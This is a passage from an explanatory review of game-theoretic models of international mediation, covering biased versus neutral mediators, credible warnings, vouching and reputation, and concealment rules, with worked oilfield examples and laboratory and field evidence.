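The reason is that some honest reports make war more likely. When the signal shows that player 2 has a low cost, an honest warning cuts the risk of war from 15 percent to 5. When the signal shows a high cost, an honest report encourages player 1 to offer less and raises the risk from 10 percent to 20. The two signals are equally likely, so the overall risk is 12.5 percent, the same as with a neutral mediator whom player 1 ignored. Player 1 does slightly better, with an expected payoff of 41.0 instead of 40.6, because it can fit its offer to the opponent it probably faces.

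The results change with the highest cost that player 2 might face, and with how often the signal is wrong. Calculations from Kydd's formulas, with the other values unchanged, give these risks of war:

| Highest possible cost to player 2 | No credible mediator | Honest reports, signal wrong 40% of the time | Honest reports, signal wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
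| 40 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 70 | 28.6% | 21.4% | 2.9% |

When player 2's cost of war cannot exceed 30, player 1 is so worried about war that it offers the full 60 even without a mediator's report. A warning cannot raise that offer, but a report of high cost can lead player 1 to risk war by offering less. When the cost may be as high as 70, player 1 is confident enough to concede nothing. A report of high cost cannot lower that offer, but a warning may persuade player 1 to raise it. Between these extremes, reports can raise or lower the offer. With the less accurate signal and a highest cost of 40, the two effects cancel exactly because Kydd assumes that all of player 2's possible costs are equally likely.

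A credible mediator therefore helps peace most when it is well informed and speaks to a party that would otherwise refuse to make concessions. Argentina seems to have been such a party, because Galtieri was certain that Britain would not fight. But a party already frightened into large concessions may become more willing to risk war after talking to an honest, friendly mediator.

Kydd cites two statistical studies to support his claim that mediation reduces conflict. William Dixon found that mediation and communication were associated with less escalation and more peaceful settlements in 640 disputes between states, and Barbara Walter found that governments and rebels were 39 percent more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator's help. Neither study separates warnings from the other things mediators do, so neither can show whether warnings had the effect Kydd describes.

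### The evidence from alliances

Kydd draws two predictions from the model. Mediators who warn a party about its opponent's resolve should succeed only if they are biased toward the party they are warning. And when biased mediation succeeds, the favoured party should concede more than parties usually do under neutral mediators.

For the first, he cites Patrick Regan's finding that neutral interventions in civil wars were associated with longer conflicts than biased ones. But Regan studied third-party interventions, which need not involve a warning about resolve. A war might also end sooner because an outsider helped one side win.

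Christopher Gelpi studied crises between 1918 and 1988 in which state leaders mediated, and his results are closer to the second prediction. He found that the challenger in a crisis did worse if it was allied with the mediator, and the effect was large and statistically significant. This fits Kydd's account of a friend persuading a party to give ground, but it also fits Gelpi's own explanation that states use alliances to restrain their allies. Kydd concedes that many of the mediators were great powers and may have used rewards and threats. An ally's threat to withhold weapons can work even if the party doesn't believe what the ally says about the enemy's resolve.

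The prediction does not follow from the model in every case, either. In the worked example, player 1 offers 55 without a credible mediator. With an honest mediator, it offers about 58 after a warning and 50 after a report of high cost, for an average of slightly over 54. The favoured party therefore concedes more when the mediator warns it, but not necessarily more on average. To test Kydd's argument properly, researchers would need to know what mediators told their allies.

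### Moderate mediators

*Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (Rauchhaus, 2006) uses a model much like Kydd's but reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. Kydd later attributed the disagreement to different definitions of bias, according to *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* (Salamanca, 2023).

In Rauchhaus's model, the mediator has an ideal settlement and a separate concern for avoiding war. He calls the mediator impartial if its ideal lies anywhere between the two settlements the parties might reach, so an impartial mediator is moderate rather than indifferent. He treats a mediator whose dominant concern is avoiding war as a separate type. Kydd had not considered the moderate types, and Rauchhaus identifies them as part of the reason why impartial mediators may do better.

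The oilfield dispute shows why a moderate mediator can be credible. Government A could offer B 40 and keep 60, or gamble by offering 10 and keeping 90. A mediator that thinks A should ideally get 80 prefers the 90–10 split, because 90 is closer to 80 than 60 is. If it is fairly sure that B is weak, it has a reason to say so, and A can therefore take its warnings seriously. A mediator that thinks A should get 65 prefers 60–40 and will always say that B is ready to fight.

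Rauchhaus would call both mediators impartial, because 65 and 80 both lie between 60 and 90. Kydd's definition makes the first biased toward A and the second toward B, at least for these two settlements. Rauchhaus and Kydd would still agree on which mediator A should listen to. Fey and Ramsay likewise note that Rauchhaus's impartial mediators are credible only if their preferences and the parties' existing beliefs meet certain conditions.

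A moderate mediator may still have an advantage over a partisan one. Because it wants an even split, it opposes whichever side asks for more, so it might be able to warn each government credibly at different points in the bargaining, while a committed friend of A could credibly warn only A. Kydd mentions, but does not model, a related case in which the mediator agrees with one party on one issue and with the other party on another.

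Rauchhaus also tested his argument on a data set of disputes between states, in which researchers rated each third party's bias on a five-point scale using evidence such as aid, public statements and past relations. He found that impartial mediators generally outperformed biased ones, and that mediation aimed at reducing the parties' uncertainty worked better than coercion. But a third party that aided neither side might have been moderate, or indifferent to the terms, and the ratings do not distinguish the two. The result is evidence against strong partisanship in general, but it does not settle whether a mediator who only wants peace can give a credible warning.

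Alastair Smith and Allan Stam also published a model in 2003 in which biased mediators are ineffective. In Salamanca's account, the definition of bias matters less here than the kind of disagreement between the parties. In Kydd's model, player 2 knows its own cost of fighting and player 1 wants to learn it. Smith and Stam instead describe a war as a series of battles over pieces of territory. The two sides disagree about who is likely to win the next battle, and each thinks the other is wrong, so neither sees a reason to adopt its opponent's view of the military balance. A friend of Argentina might have been able to convince Galtieri that Britain meant to fight, and still have failed to change his mind about which side would win.

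### How the mediator learns about resolve

Kydd's model takes the mediator's signal as given. Salamanca objects that outsiders usually know no more about the parties than the parties know about each other, unless they have talked to them. He argues that Haig was not convinced at first that Britain would fight, and probably came to believe it by talking to Margaret Thatcher's government, which wanted him to.

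A party will bluff to a mediator as readily as to its enemy, so the mediator needs other sources of information. Kydd suggests research, third parties and intelligence services, which are more likely to reveal some facts than others. The Russian foreign minister spoke of reliable information that NATO was preparing a ground invasion, and such preparations leave physical evidence. It would have been harder to find independent evidence of whether Thatcher's cabinet would order an attack.

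Fey and Ramsay prove that a mediator who learns only from the two sides' messages cannot help them reach any outcome that they couldn't also have reached by talking directly. This holds whatever the mediator's preferences, and however many public or private messages it exchanges with them. If A believes the mediator, a weak B will tell the mediator the same thing a strong B would, because that brings a better offer. If A ignores the mediator, B can safely tell the truth, but doing so changes nothing. Bias does not help, because even a mediator loyal to A can tell A only what B chose to say.

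The proof assumes that the parties are uncertain about each other's costs of war, that either can fight instead of accepting a deal, and that the mediator cannot reward or punish them. Fey and Ramsay note that other researchers reached different results when parties are uncertain about who would win. Within those limits, outside information is more fundamental than bias, because Fey and Ramsay showed that no mediator can help without it. Kydd and Rauchhaus each showed that certain mediators can help if they have it.

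Fey and Ramsay give Robert Gates as an example of a mediator with an outside source of information. The United States sent him to India and Pakistan during their crisis of 1990. He shared American intelligence and the results of war games with both governments, and told each that it would gain nothing from a war. Fey and Ramsay also re-examined data on disputes between states and found that mediators who only passed on information, with no outside source of it, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. Burcu Savun's statistics, which they cite, are consistent with this finding.

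The person who has outside information may be the wrong person to deliver it. Kydd notes that Haig's long association with British officials made him a good judge of British intentions but also made his warnings useless to Argentina. An effective mediator needs to be close to the party it warns and well informed about that party's enemy, but people who know the enemy well often come to share its views.

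In Salamanca's model, the mediator gets its information from the parties. It can still help because it commits in advance to a rule for turning what one party tells it in private into a recommendation to the other. The mediator has no stake in how the dispute ends, and is "biased" only in the sense that it has chosen the rule that serves one party best. If the informed party is likely to misrepresent its position, no such mediator succeeds. Otherwise, bias matters only if the parties' interests diverge sharply. In that case, only a mediator that favours the uninformed party is effective, because one that favours the informed party protects it by passing on no information.

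Salamanca and Kydd therefore agree that bias can help when it favors the party that lacks information. They disagree about whether a mediator can be trusted to follow a rule. Kydd argued that the mediators in models of this kind are automatons that follow a rule, and that to keep the parties honest they must sometimes let a conflict happen when they know enough to prevent it. A real mediator who wanted peace would be tempted to break the rule.

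### Acceptance and repeated dealings

If player 1 should listen only to its friends, player 2 has to accept a mediator who favours its opponent. A player 2 with high resolve may gladly accept one, as NATO did in 1999, because it wants someone to deliver a credible warning. A player 2 that is bluffing would rather avoid a mediator who might expose it. Kydd's 2002 draft suggested that even irresolute parties will accept such a mediator if the social norm is to see refusal as a sign of weakness.

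Salamanca gets a similar result without assuming a norm. Refusing mediation would reveal something about the informed party, so it may accept an unfavourable mediator to hide whether it has anything to lose. It refuses only when mediation would leave it worse off whatever its private information. The 2024 paper *Biased Mediation* also models the parties' choice of mediator. When each party knows much that the other doesn't, they accept a biased mediator as long as the bias is not too strong, and the mediators they accept are as effective as unbiased ones.

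Kydd's players also meet only once, so the mediator has no reputation to protect. A professional who hopes to mediate again might refuse to give a false warning even if it would bring peace. Kydd later argued that a reputation for honesty can make neutral mediators effective. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues suggest that democratic governments have an advantage because their press is more likely to expose a mediator's deceit. A democratic mediator therefore has more to lose by lying, and parties have more reason to trust it.

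But false warnings are hard to expose when they work. Player 1 makes a generous offer, player 2 accepts it, and nobody finds out whether player 2 would have fought for more. The mediator's warning gets a clear test only if player 1 ignores it, as Galtieri did. A reputation for honest warnings may therefore depend on leaks and archives, or on the mediator's record of telling parties that their opponents were bluffing.

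## Vouching that each side will keep its word

Two sides can agree on terms and still refuse to carry them out, because each fears the other will cheat. Suppose governments A and B have agreed to split the oilfield, and both must pull their troops back on the same day. Each would withdraw if it knew the other would too. But a government that withdraws alone risks being attacked, so if either doubts the other enough, both stay where they are.

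Some governments in A's position would keep the deal and others would not, and B doesn't know which kind it faces. In the commitment problem described earlier, B knew that A would have reason to attack, so no statement about A's good intentions could help. Here, a mediator who knows something about A can tell B. Herbert Kelman, who led unofficial workshops on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, thought that efforts like these helped make the Oslo agreement possible by persuading each side that the other was committed to a settlement "largely out of its own interest".

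Kydd (2005) argues in *The Honest Broker* that a mediator who favours one side cannot build trust between the two by vouching for them, unless it has a reputation to protect. This is almost the reverse of his conclusion about warnings.

### The payoffs from trust and betrayal

In Kydd's model, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In a peace process, this might mean withdrawing or attacking. The mediator also cares about the result:

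| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 | ρ |
| Player 1 exploits player 2 | b₁ | −a₂ | β₁ |
| Player 2 exploits player 1 | −a₁ | b₂ | β₂ |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here *b* is what a player gains by exploiting the other, and *a* is what a player loses when the other exploits it. The mediator gets a reward of ρ when both players cooperate, and β₁ or β₂, which can be positive or negative, when one exploits the other.

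Each player knows its own *b* but not the other's. A player whose *b* is above 1 gains more by cheating a cooperative partner than by cooperating, so it always defects. Kydd calls such players untrustworthy. Players with a lower *b* are trustworthy, but they may still defect out of fear.

Suppose each party gains 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. A party that exploits the other gains 0.5, and the one exploited loses 1. If a party thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*, it gets 2*p* − 1 on average from cooperating and 0.5*p* from defecting. Cooperating is better only if *p* is at least 2/3, so a party with no wish to cheat will still defect if it thinks the other is 60 percent likely to cooperate. If B hears something bad about A, B becomes less likely to cooperate, which gives A more reason to defect.

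The mediator has some evidence about both players, such as how they behaved in an earlier dispute. The evidence is imperfect because the temptation to cheat depends partly on a player's character and partly on the issue. The mediator speaks to each player privately about the other and does not have to tell the truth.

A mediator's honest reports can be valuable. Suppose half the governments that A might face have good records and a 90 percent chance of cooperating, while the other half have bad records and a 20 percent chance. If A cannot tell them apart, it sees a 55 percent chance of cooperation, which is too low for A to accept, so it refuses them all. An honest mediator who knows the records lets A make deals with the governments that have good ones. A mediator who vouches for everyone leaves A's estimate at 55 percent, so A still refuses.

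### Which mediators tell the truth

Now suppose B has a bad record, so the mediator gives only a 20 percent chance that B will cooperate. The mediator values cooperation at 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that A cooperates if the mediator vouches for B, and that a warning ends the deal and leaves everyone with 0. The mediator's choice then depends on how it feels about seeing B exploit A:

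| Mediator | Its payoff if B exploits A | Its average payoff from vouching for B | What it tells A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours B | +0.5 | 0.6 | B is trustworthy |
| Wants only cooperation | 0 | 0.2 | B is trustworthy |
| Slightly dislikes exploitation | −0.1 | 0.12 | B is trustworthy |
| Strongly dislikes exploitation | −0.5 | −0.2 | B is not trustworthy |

A mediator who wants only cooperation will vouch for B even when B will probably cheat, because even a small chance of success is better than none. A mediator who favours B has even more reason to vouch for it. A can work this out and will ignore both mediators.

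Let *e* be the mediator's loss from exploitation, on a scale where cooperation is worth 1 to it. If B has a 20 percent chance of cooperating, vouching for B is worth 0.2 − 0.8*e* to the mediator. This is negative only if *e* is above 0.25, so a mediator with a lower *e* would not give an honest warning. If B has a good record and a 90 percent chance of cooperating, vouching is worth 0.9 − 0.1*e*, which is positive only if *e* is below 9. A mediator with a higher *e* would warn A even against a partner this likely to keep its word.

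Kydd calls a mediator "exploitation averse" if it would rather see no deal than see either side exploit the other. He proves that when the parties and the mediator deal with each other only once, no other kind of mediator can be honest with both sides. But being exploitation averse is not always enough, since the mediator in the example still lies if it dislikes exploitation only slightly.

A mediator that favours side A may be honest with A about whether side B can be trusted, because it does not want B to cheat A. But it would not mind A cheating B, so it will tell B that A is trustworthy regardless of what it knows. If only A has doubts, this mediator may therefore be able to reassure it. If both sides have doubts, each needs to hear from someone who would not want it to be cheated.

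### Why moderate mediators dislike exploitation

Kydd shows that a mediator that isn't fond of both sides can still be exploitation averse if it wants a compromise. He treats a renewed war as having three possible results: victory for one side, victory for the other, or a stalemate that leaves the parties with the terms they had been discussing. A side that attacks while the other is keeping the agreement is more likely to win outright, and a moderate mediator dislikes outright victory by either side.

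Suppose that if both governments reject the deal, each has a 20 percent chance of victory and there is a 60 percent chance of stalemate. If B attacks while A is withdrawing, B's chance of victory rises to 50 percent, A's falls to 10 percent, and the chance of stalemate falls to 40 percent. A moderate mediator values the compromise or a stalemate at 1 and victory by either side at 0. Warning A is worth 0.6. Vouching for B, which still has only a 20 percent chance of cooperating, is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the mediator prefers to warn A.

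This leaves out how much a war would harm the mediator. A warning makes war certain, while vouching for B leaves a 20 percent chance of avoiding it. If the harm to the mediator would exceed 0.4, it values that chance more than preventing a betrayal, so it vouches for B. A mediator can therefore want a fair compromise and still be too afraid of war for anyone to believe what it says. Kydd (2006) therefore lists three requirements in the published version of the model, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*: the mediator must care about the issue, want a moderate settlement, and not find conflict too harmful.

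Young's advice that mediators should have nothing to gain from aiding either side is thus only partly right for vouching. A moderate mediator has nothing to gain from helping one side win, but has a stake in the terms. Kydd applies this to George Mitchell, the former American senator who mediated in Northern Ireland. Two Unionist parties walked out at first, and Mitchell recalls a complaint that choosing him was like choosing an American Serb to preside over talks on Croatia. He assured the parties that his only interest was to help them and the people of Northern Ireland. Kydd points out that if they had taken this to mean he had no view on the terms and only wanted the conflict to end, they would have had no reason to believe him when he vouched for anyone. But Kydd does not show how the parties understood the assurance, or whether their trust in one another depended on Mitchell's word.

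In the model, the players know what the mediator wants, but real parties have to guess. If B wrongly thinks a moderate mediator is A's friend, B will ignore the mediator's assurances about A. Perceived neutrality therefore matters in the sense that each side must believe the mediator would not be content to see that side cheated by the other.

### A reputation to protect

A false assurance is easier to expose than a false warning. If the mediator vouches for B and B then attacks, everyone can see that the assurance was wrong.

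Kydd extends his model to a mediator who works on many disputes, each with new players. The parties keep hiring the mediator until someone it has vouched for defects, and then nobody hires it again. This rule sometimes punishes honest mistakes, since even a government with a good record may cheat. But it also gives the mediator a reason not to lie, because in the example, vouching for a bad partner ends its career 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a good one.

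The prospect of future work can give a mediator a reason to be honest even if it doesn't care who exploits whom. Let *V* be what it expects to gain from later disputes if it keeps its reputation. When B has a bad record, vouching for B gives the mediator 0.2 now and a 20 percent chance of keeping *V*. If it gives a warning instead, it gets nothing now but is certain to keep *V*. The mediator therefore does better by being honest if *V* is above 0.25.

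A mediator who favours B gets an extra benefit when B exploits A, so it needs more future work to keep it honest. How much future work it can expect depends on the chance that another dispute will come along each time. Applying Kydd's formula to the mediator's reports to A, with good and bad records equally common, gives these results:

- If the chance of another dispute is 30 percent, even a mediator who does not favour B will lie.
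- If it is 50 percent, the mediator is honest as long as it gains no more than about 0.19 when B exploits A.
- If it is 70 percent, the limit rises to about 0.77.

A reputation can therefore offset some bias, and can offset more when the mediator expects a long career. But Kydd proves that there is always a limit, because a mediator who gains enough from its favourite's cheating will sacrifice its career for that gain.

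Kydd thinks this favours organizations such as the United Nations, and the Scandinavian countries that specialize in mediation, over leaders with one chance at a major success. When President Clinton brought Israeli and Palestinian leaders to Camp David in 2000, he stood to gain enormously from an agreement and could hardly expect to mediate anything as important again.

The argument may also explain why people in conflicts in Central America sometimes preferred local mediators with ties to one side. Paul Wehr and John Paul Lederach wrote that people trusted these mediators partly because they "do not leave the postnegotiation situation". They had to go on living with the people they had vouched for. Kydd also cites Jacob Bercovitch and Allison Houston, who studied 364 mediation efforts after 1945 and found that mediators from the same bloc as the parties tended to be more successful. That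 finding is harder to interpret, because a mediator from the same bloc may also have more leverage over the parties.

### The merchant judges

Kydd cites the judges who served merchants at medieval trade fairs as an example of people with a strong reason to vouch honestly. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), Milgrom, North and Weingast modelled how such a judge could enable trade between strangers who would never meet again and whom no state could force to pay.

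Before making a deal, a merchant pays the judge a fee to learn whether the other merchant has any unpaid judgments. If so, he refuses to trade. If one merchant then cheats the other, the victim can complain to the judge, who may award damages. The cheat can refuse to pay, but the judge records the refusal, and nobody will trade with the cheat again. In one numerical example, cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, and consulting the judge costs a third of the honest profit. Merchants still stay honest if they value the next trade at least 90 percent as much as the present one.

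The judge might abuse this power by threatening to invent an unpaid judgment unless a merchant pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that merchants can protect themselves if they expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand every time. They then refuse to pay and stop consulting the judge, who loses the fee and gets no bribe. The hardest abuse to prevent seems to be the judge taking a bribe from a merchant who does have an unpaid judgment and wants to hide it. The judge would then be vouching for a cheat, as Kydd's mediator is also tempted to do.

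The model may not describe what happened at the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the thirteenth century. Milgrom and colleagues call it a stylization but argue that much of it matches practice there. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, reply that "there were no private judges" at the fairs. The fair wardens were officials of the counts of Champagne, and by the 1260s they could fine and imprison merchants and confiscate their goods. Merchants could also use town and church courts.

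If they are right, the fairs are poor evidence that a reputation is enough without force, but still some evidence that the need for future business encourages fairness. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that competition between courts gave each a reason to judge impartially. Foreign merchants sometimes chose the town courts over the count's, and court fees were the towns' only regular source of revenue.

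### Peacekeepers as monitors

Oestman and Wilson (2023) tested a related idea about peacekeepers, who monitor whether former enemies are keeping an agreement. For *The Effect of Biased Peacekeepers on Building Trust*, they ran a laboratory experiment with 144 participants at Rice University in Texas. They divided the participants into two groups and created some hostility by letting each group pay to destroy the other's lottery tickets. On average, the groups destroyed between 28 and 52 percent of the tickets.

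Each participant then played a trust game with four members of the other group in turn. The first player could send money to the second. The experimenters tripled it, and the second player decided how much to return. Half the time, an "accident" destroyed between a quarter and all of the money on its way back, so a first player who got little could not tell bad luck from cheating. Some participants had no monitor, some had a computerized monitor that always reported truthfully whether there had been an accident, and some had one that gave a false report half the time, always to the second player's advantage.

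On average, first players sent more with the truthful monitor than with the biased one, and second players returned a larger share. But neither difference was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.11 for the amount sent and 0.06 for the share returned), though one test found that the distributions of amounts sent differed. Oestman and Wilson call the results "weak", and their tests seem to treat each player's four decisions as independent, which would make the results look stronger than they are.

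They also conclude that biased monitors impede trust, a stronger claim than their data support. First players sent about as much with a biased monitor as with none, and second players returned significantly more. At worst, a biased monitor made no difference, and it may have discouraged some cheating because it told the truth half the time.

More importantly for Kydd's argument, the experimenters fixed each monitor's honesty in advance. The monitors had no preferences, and the participants knew how often each monitor lied. The experiment therefore tests whether honest reports build trust, but not whether a partisan monitor would report honestly.

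Field research in Mali comes closer to that question, because it involves real peacekeepers whom people might see as partial. In *Do UN Peacekeepers Reduce Communal Violence*, Nomikos (2020) told people in three places about a land dispute between two families from different ethnic groups and asked whether it would turn violent. He told some of them, chosen at random, that a United Nations or French patrol had discovered the dispute. Fewer people expected violence when the patrol was from the United Nations than when it was French.

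Nomikos also ran an experiment on cooperation in Mali, which WashU's *Keeping the peace* dates to February and March 2016. People were more willing to cooperate across ethnic lines when the enforcers were United Nations peacekeepers than when they were French peacekeepers or when there were none. He attributes this to people seeing the United Nations as unbiased, and his follow-up interviews and surveys support that explanation.

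The comparison with France makes it hard to isolate the effect of perceived bias. *Developing Empirical Tests of the Theory* explains that Nomikos chose France as a former colonial power that people were likely to see as biased. But people in Mali may distrust French soldiers for other reasons, or expect them to handle a land dispute differently. Peacekeepers can also step in to stop violence, whereas a mediator who vouches for someone offers only information. The Malian evidence suggests that perceived impartiality helps outsiders keep the peace between communities, but it does not isolate the effect of people believing what the outsiders say.

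### Warning one side and reassuring both

Kydd's two arguments are compatible because the mediator has to convince different parties in each. A warning like the one in Kydd (2003) has to convince only the party that receives it, and a mediator who favours that party can do this. When two parties distrust each other, both need reassurance, and a mediator who favours one cannot convince the other.

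A mediator that favors one side can be honest with that side in both situations. Russia could credibly warn Milošević in 1999 that NATO was ready to invade, and by the same reasoning it could have told him honestly whether NATO was likely to keep its promises. But if Russia's envoy, Chernomyrdin, had assured NATO that Milošević would keep his promises, NATO would have had little reason to believe the assurance unless Russia cared more about its reputation as a mediator than about Serbia.

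## Keeping secrets and drafting proposals

Game theorists have found that even a mediator who knows only what the parties say can prevent some wars by keeping part of it secret.

The mediator in their models hears each side in private, then either recommends a settlement or walks out, following a fixed rule that both sides know in advance. The parties can lie to the mediator and refuse what it recommends, so the rule has to meet two conditions. First, neither party should expect to do better by lying. Second, each party should expect to do at least as well by accepting a recommendation as by fighting, given what the recommendation reveals about its opponent. Roger Myerson proved that rules of this kind can reproduce any result the parties could reach through a more elaborate exchange of messages, so theorists can look for the best rule among them.

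### How withholding information can prevent a war

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) applies this idea to two governments that do not know each other's strength. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) turns the model into an experimental game, with numbers that make the model easy to follow.

Suppose governments A and B are dividing an oilfield worth 100, and a war would destroy 30 of it. Each government is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only it knows which. A strong government beats a weak one and takes the remaining 70. Two governments of equal strength get 35 each on average. A strong government therefore expects 52.5 from war, the average of 70 and 35, so it refuses an even split. As a result, two strong governments may fight and get an average of 35 each when both could have had 50.

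The best rule for the mediator is this:

| What the governments report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 70–30 for the strong one five times in eight, and 50–50 otherwise |
| Both strong | Recommends 50–50 half the time, and otherwise walks out, which leads to war |

A strong government that receives a recommendation of 50–50 cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. If everyone has been honest, the chance that the opponent is weak is three in seven. Fighting would then bring the government 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50 on average, the same as accepting. If it knew that the opponent was weak, it would fight, because war would bring it 70. A weak government always does better to accept, since it would get at most 35 from a war.

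A weak government also does as well on average by being honest as by lying. If it admits its weakness, it gets 50 against a weak opponent and an average of 37.5 against a strong one, or 43.75 overall. If it claims to be strong, it gets an average of 62.5 against a weak opponent. Against a strong one, it gets 50 half the time and loses everything in a war the other half. Its overall average is again 43.75.

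War now happens only when both governments are strong and the mediator walks out, a risk of 12.5 percent. If the mediator instead recommended 70–30 whenever a strong government faced a weak one, an honest weak government would get only 40 on average. To stop it from claiming to be strong, the mediator would have to walk out on four of every five pairs of strong governments, and the risk of war would be 20 percent. Hörner and colleagues' formulas give the same 20 percent for the best honest talks without a mediator, in which each government hears directly whether the other claims to be strong or weak. If the governments exchange no information, the lowest possible risk is 50 percent.

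Hörner and colleagues also find that an arbitrator who could impose a settlement would do no better than the mediator. An arbitrator would give a strong government 62.5 against a weak one. A mediator cannot recommend that split, because the strong government would realize that its opponent was weak and fight for 70. But the mediator can give it 62.5 on average by sometimes recommending 70 and sometimes 50.

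With these payoffs, concealment improves on direct talks only if the chance that a government is strong is between 40 and about 57 percent. Honest direct talks do just as well when strong governments are rarer, and when they are more common, even a strong government is worried enough about its opponent to accept an even split without a mediator's help. Hörner and colleagues show that a mediator also has an advantage when war would be more destructive than in this example.

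They assume that the mediator is unbiased, but the parties need it to be discreet. Suppose B suspects that the mediator is A's friend and expects it to recommend 70–30 whenever A is strong and B is weak, but otherwise to follow the rule. B would then get 40 on average by admitting weakness and 43.75 by claiming strength, so it would lie. A neutral mediator who gossips could not do the job, but one with closer ties to A could if B were certain that it would keep B's secrets and follow the rule.

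### Walking out when a deal exists

When both governments report that they are strong, and the mediator believes them, it knows that a deal is available, because each would rather have 50 than the 35 it expects from war. The rule still requires the mediator to walk out half the time. A mediator that wanted peace would be tempted to recommend the deal anyway, which was Kydd's objection to such models.

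But if the parties expect the mediator always to help two strong governments in this way, a weak government can safely claim strength. It would get 62.5 on average against a weak opponent and 50 against a strong one, or 56.25 overall, compared with 43.75 if it told the truth. Weak governments would all lie, and their reports would no longer give the mediator the information it needs to help everyone else.

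Hörner and colleagues accept that their result depends on the mediator's ability to commit to walking out. They argue that without this commitment, mediators are no more effective than direct talks. Arbitrators do worse still, because in the model no party would agree to go before an arbitrator who could not commit in this way.

They reply that mediators can and do make such commitments. They point out that third parties often quit and that the conflict usually escalates afterward. They also say that mediators and disputants recognize the value of a credible threat to leave. Casella and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for professional mediators with long-term reputations, and cite a 1994 article by Brown and Ayres that describes practical ways for mediators in legal disputes to bind themselves. An institution could also make the decision instead of the mediator, for example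 by ending a mission automatically when talks reach a certain point.

This reply is more convincing for labour disputes and lawsuits than for wars. A service that handles hundreds of cases a year can show that it regularly abandons some. An envoy works on only a few wars, and because the parties' reports are secret, outsiders cannot check whether the envoy followed the rule. Following it would also mean leaving people to die in a war that one more proposal might have prevented. Few governments or international organizations would want to defend that decision in public, even if the policy saved lives overall.

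### The rule in the laboratory

Casella and colleagues tested the model with 144 participants, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. In some rounds, players sent messages directly to each other before making their demands. In others, they reported privately to a computer that followed the best rule, which the experimenters displayed on a screen. In a third set of rounds, another participant acted as mediator and could recommend anything.

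Half the sessions used the numbers above. In the other half, each player had only a one-in-three chance of being strong, and the best rule did not require the mediator to conceal anything.

| | Direct messages | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Prediction for the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of being strong: 1 in 2** | | | | |
| Weak players who admitted it | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
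| Rounds that ended in peace | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| **Chance of being strong: 1 in 3** | | | | |
| Weak players who admitted it | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Rounds that ended in peace | 49% | 40% | 46% | 77.8% |

The computer mediator made players much more honest, as the theory predicts, but it did not make peace more common. Casella and colleagues estimate that peace was about 8 percentage points less likely with a human mediator than with direct messages, after allowing for the order of the rounds and the players' experience.

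Many weak players still claimed to be strong, which made the computer withdraw more often. When players had a one-in-two chance of being strong, strong players who had reported honestly also rejected more than a third of the even splits the computer recommended.

Those rejections were often sensible. Under the best rule, a strong player does equally well by accepting an even split or fighting, so even a little dishonesty can make fighting the better choice. If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, the chance that an opponent is weak rises from 42.9 to 43.7 percent, and fighting becomes worth about 50.3, compared with 50 for an even split. If strong players also expect each other to refuse, accepting makes a difference only against a weak opponent, whom they would rather fight. Casella and colleagues prove that any dishonesty destroys the peaceful equilibrium when the rule relies on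 concealment.

This can't be the whole explanation, because peace was no more common with the computer in the sessions where it had nothing to conceal. Casella and colleagues add that the game has several equilibria, many of them less peaceful, and that players often lost little by choosing actions that made war more likely. A mediator could presumably use a rule that gave strong players a clear reason to accept, but the risk of war would then be higher even if everyone was honest.

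The human mediators sometimes walked out. The experimenters paid them 60 points if the players accepted a recommendation, 20 if either player rejected it, and 40 for refusing to mediate. In the sessions where half the players were strong, the mediators walked out on 36 percent of the pairs in which both players claimed to be strong, while the best rule requires 50 percent. So people will walk away from talks if they have a reason to, but these mediators had no way to announce a rule and convince the players that they would follow it.

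The computer mediator had no favourites, kept every secret and followed a rule that everyone could read. Its neutrality and discretion seem to have made weak players more willing to confide in it, but strong players still had to decide whether to accept less than they might win by fighting. Casella and colleagues report a more encouraging result from another experiment, in which Blume and others tested a mediator who garbled messages from one informed player to another. Honesty was greater and payoffs were moderately higher than with direct messages.

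### Secrets about strength and secrets about resolve

Fey and Ramsay prove that a mediator with no information of its own adds nothing to direct talks when the parties do not know how much a war would cost their opponents. This is compatible with Hörner and colleagues' model, in which such a mediator can help, because that model concerns a different unknown, how strong the opponents are.

A government's prospects in a war depend on its opponent's strength. If the mediator conceals that B is weak, A expects less from fighting and becomes more willing to accept an even split. B's costs of war do not affect A's prospects in the same way. In the first version of the oilfield dispute, fighting is worth 30 to A whether the war would cost B 10 or 40. A will therefore accept the same settlements whether or not the mediator hides B's costs.

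A mediator may be able to help by collecting confidential reports and revealing only part of them when each side is unsure of the other's weapons, training or allies, but one who only carries messages cannot help when the doubt is about the other side's willingness to suffer. Galtieri misjudged Britain's willingness in the Falklands, and by Fey and Ramsay's argument, a mediator's discretion would not have corrected his mistake without independent evidence of what Britain intended.

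Fey and Ramsay point out that a mediator can also investigate some facts for itself, such as how much oil lies under a disputed territory. These are mostly the same kinds of facts it could usefully conceal.

Fey and Ramsay report that Burcu Savun predicted mediation would succeed 1.4 percent of the time if the mediator had no independent information, 6 percent if it had a little, 18.2 percent if it had a moderate amount and 39.7 percent if it had a lot. However, she measured information by the mediator's embassies in the disputing countries, its trade with them and its alliances. An ally and trading partner may know more about a country, but it can also threaten to withhold weapons or offer a better trade deal. The figures therefore suggest that well-connected mediators do better, but they don't show that information is the reason.

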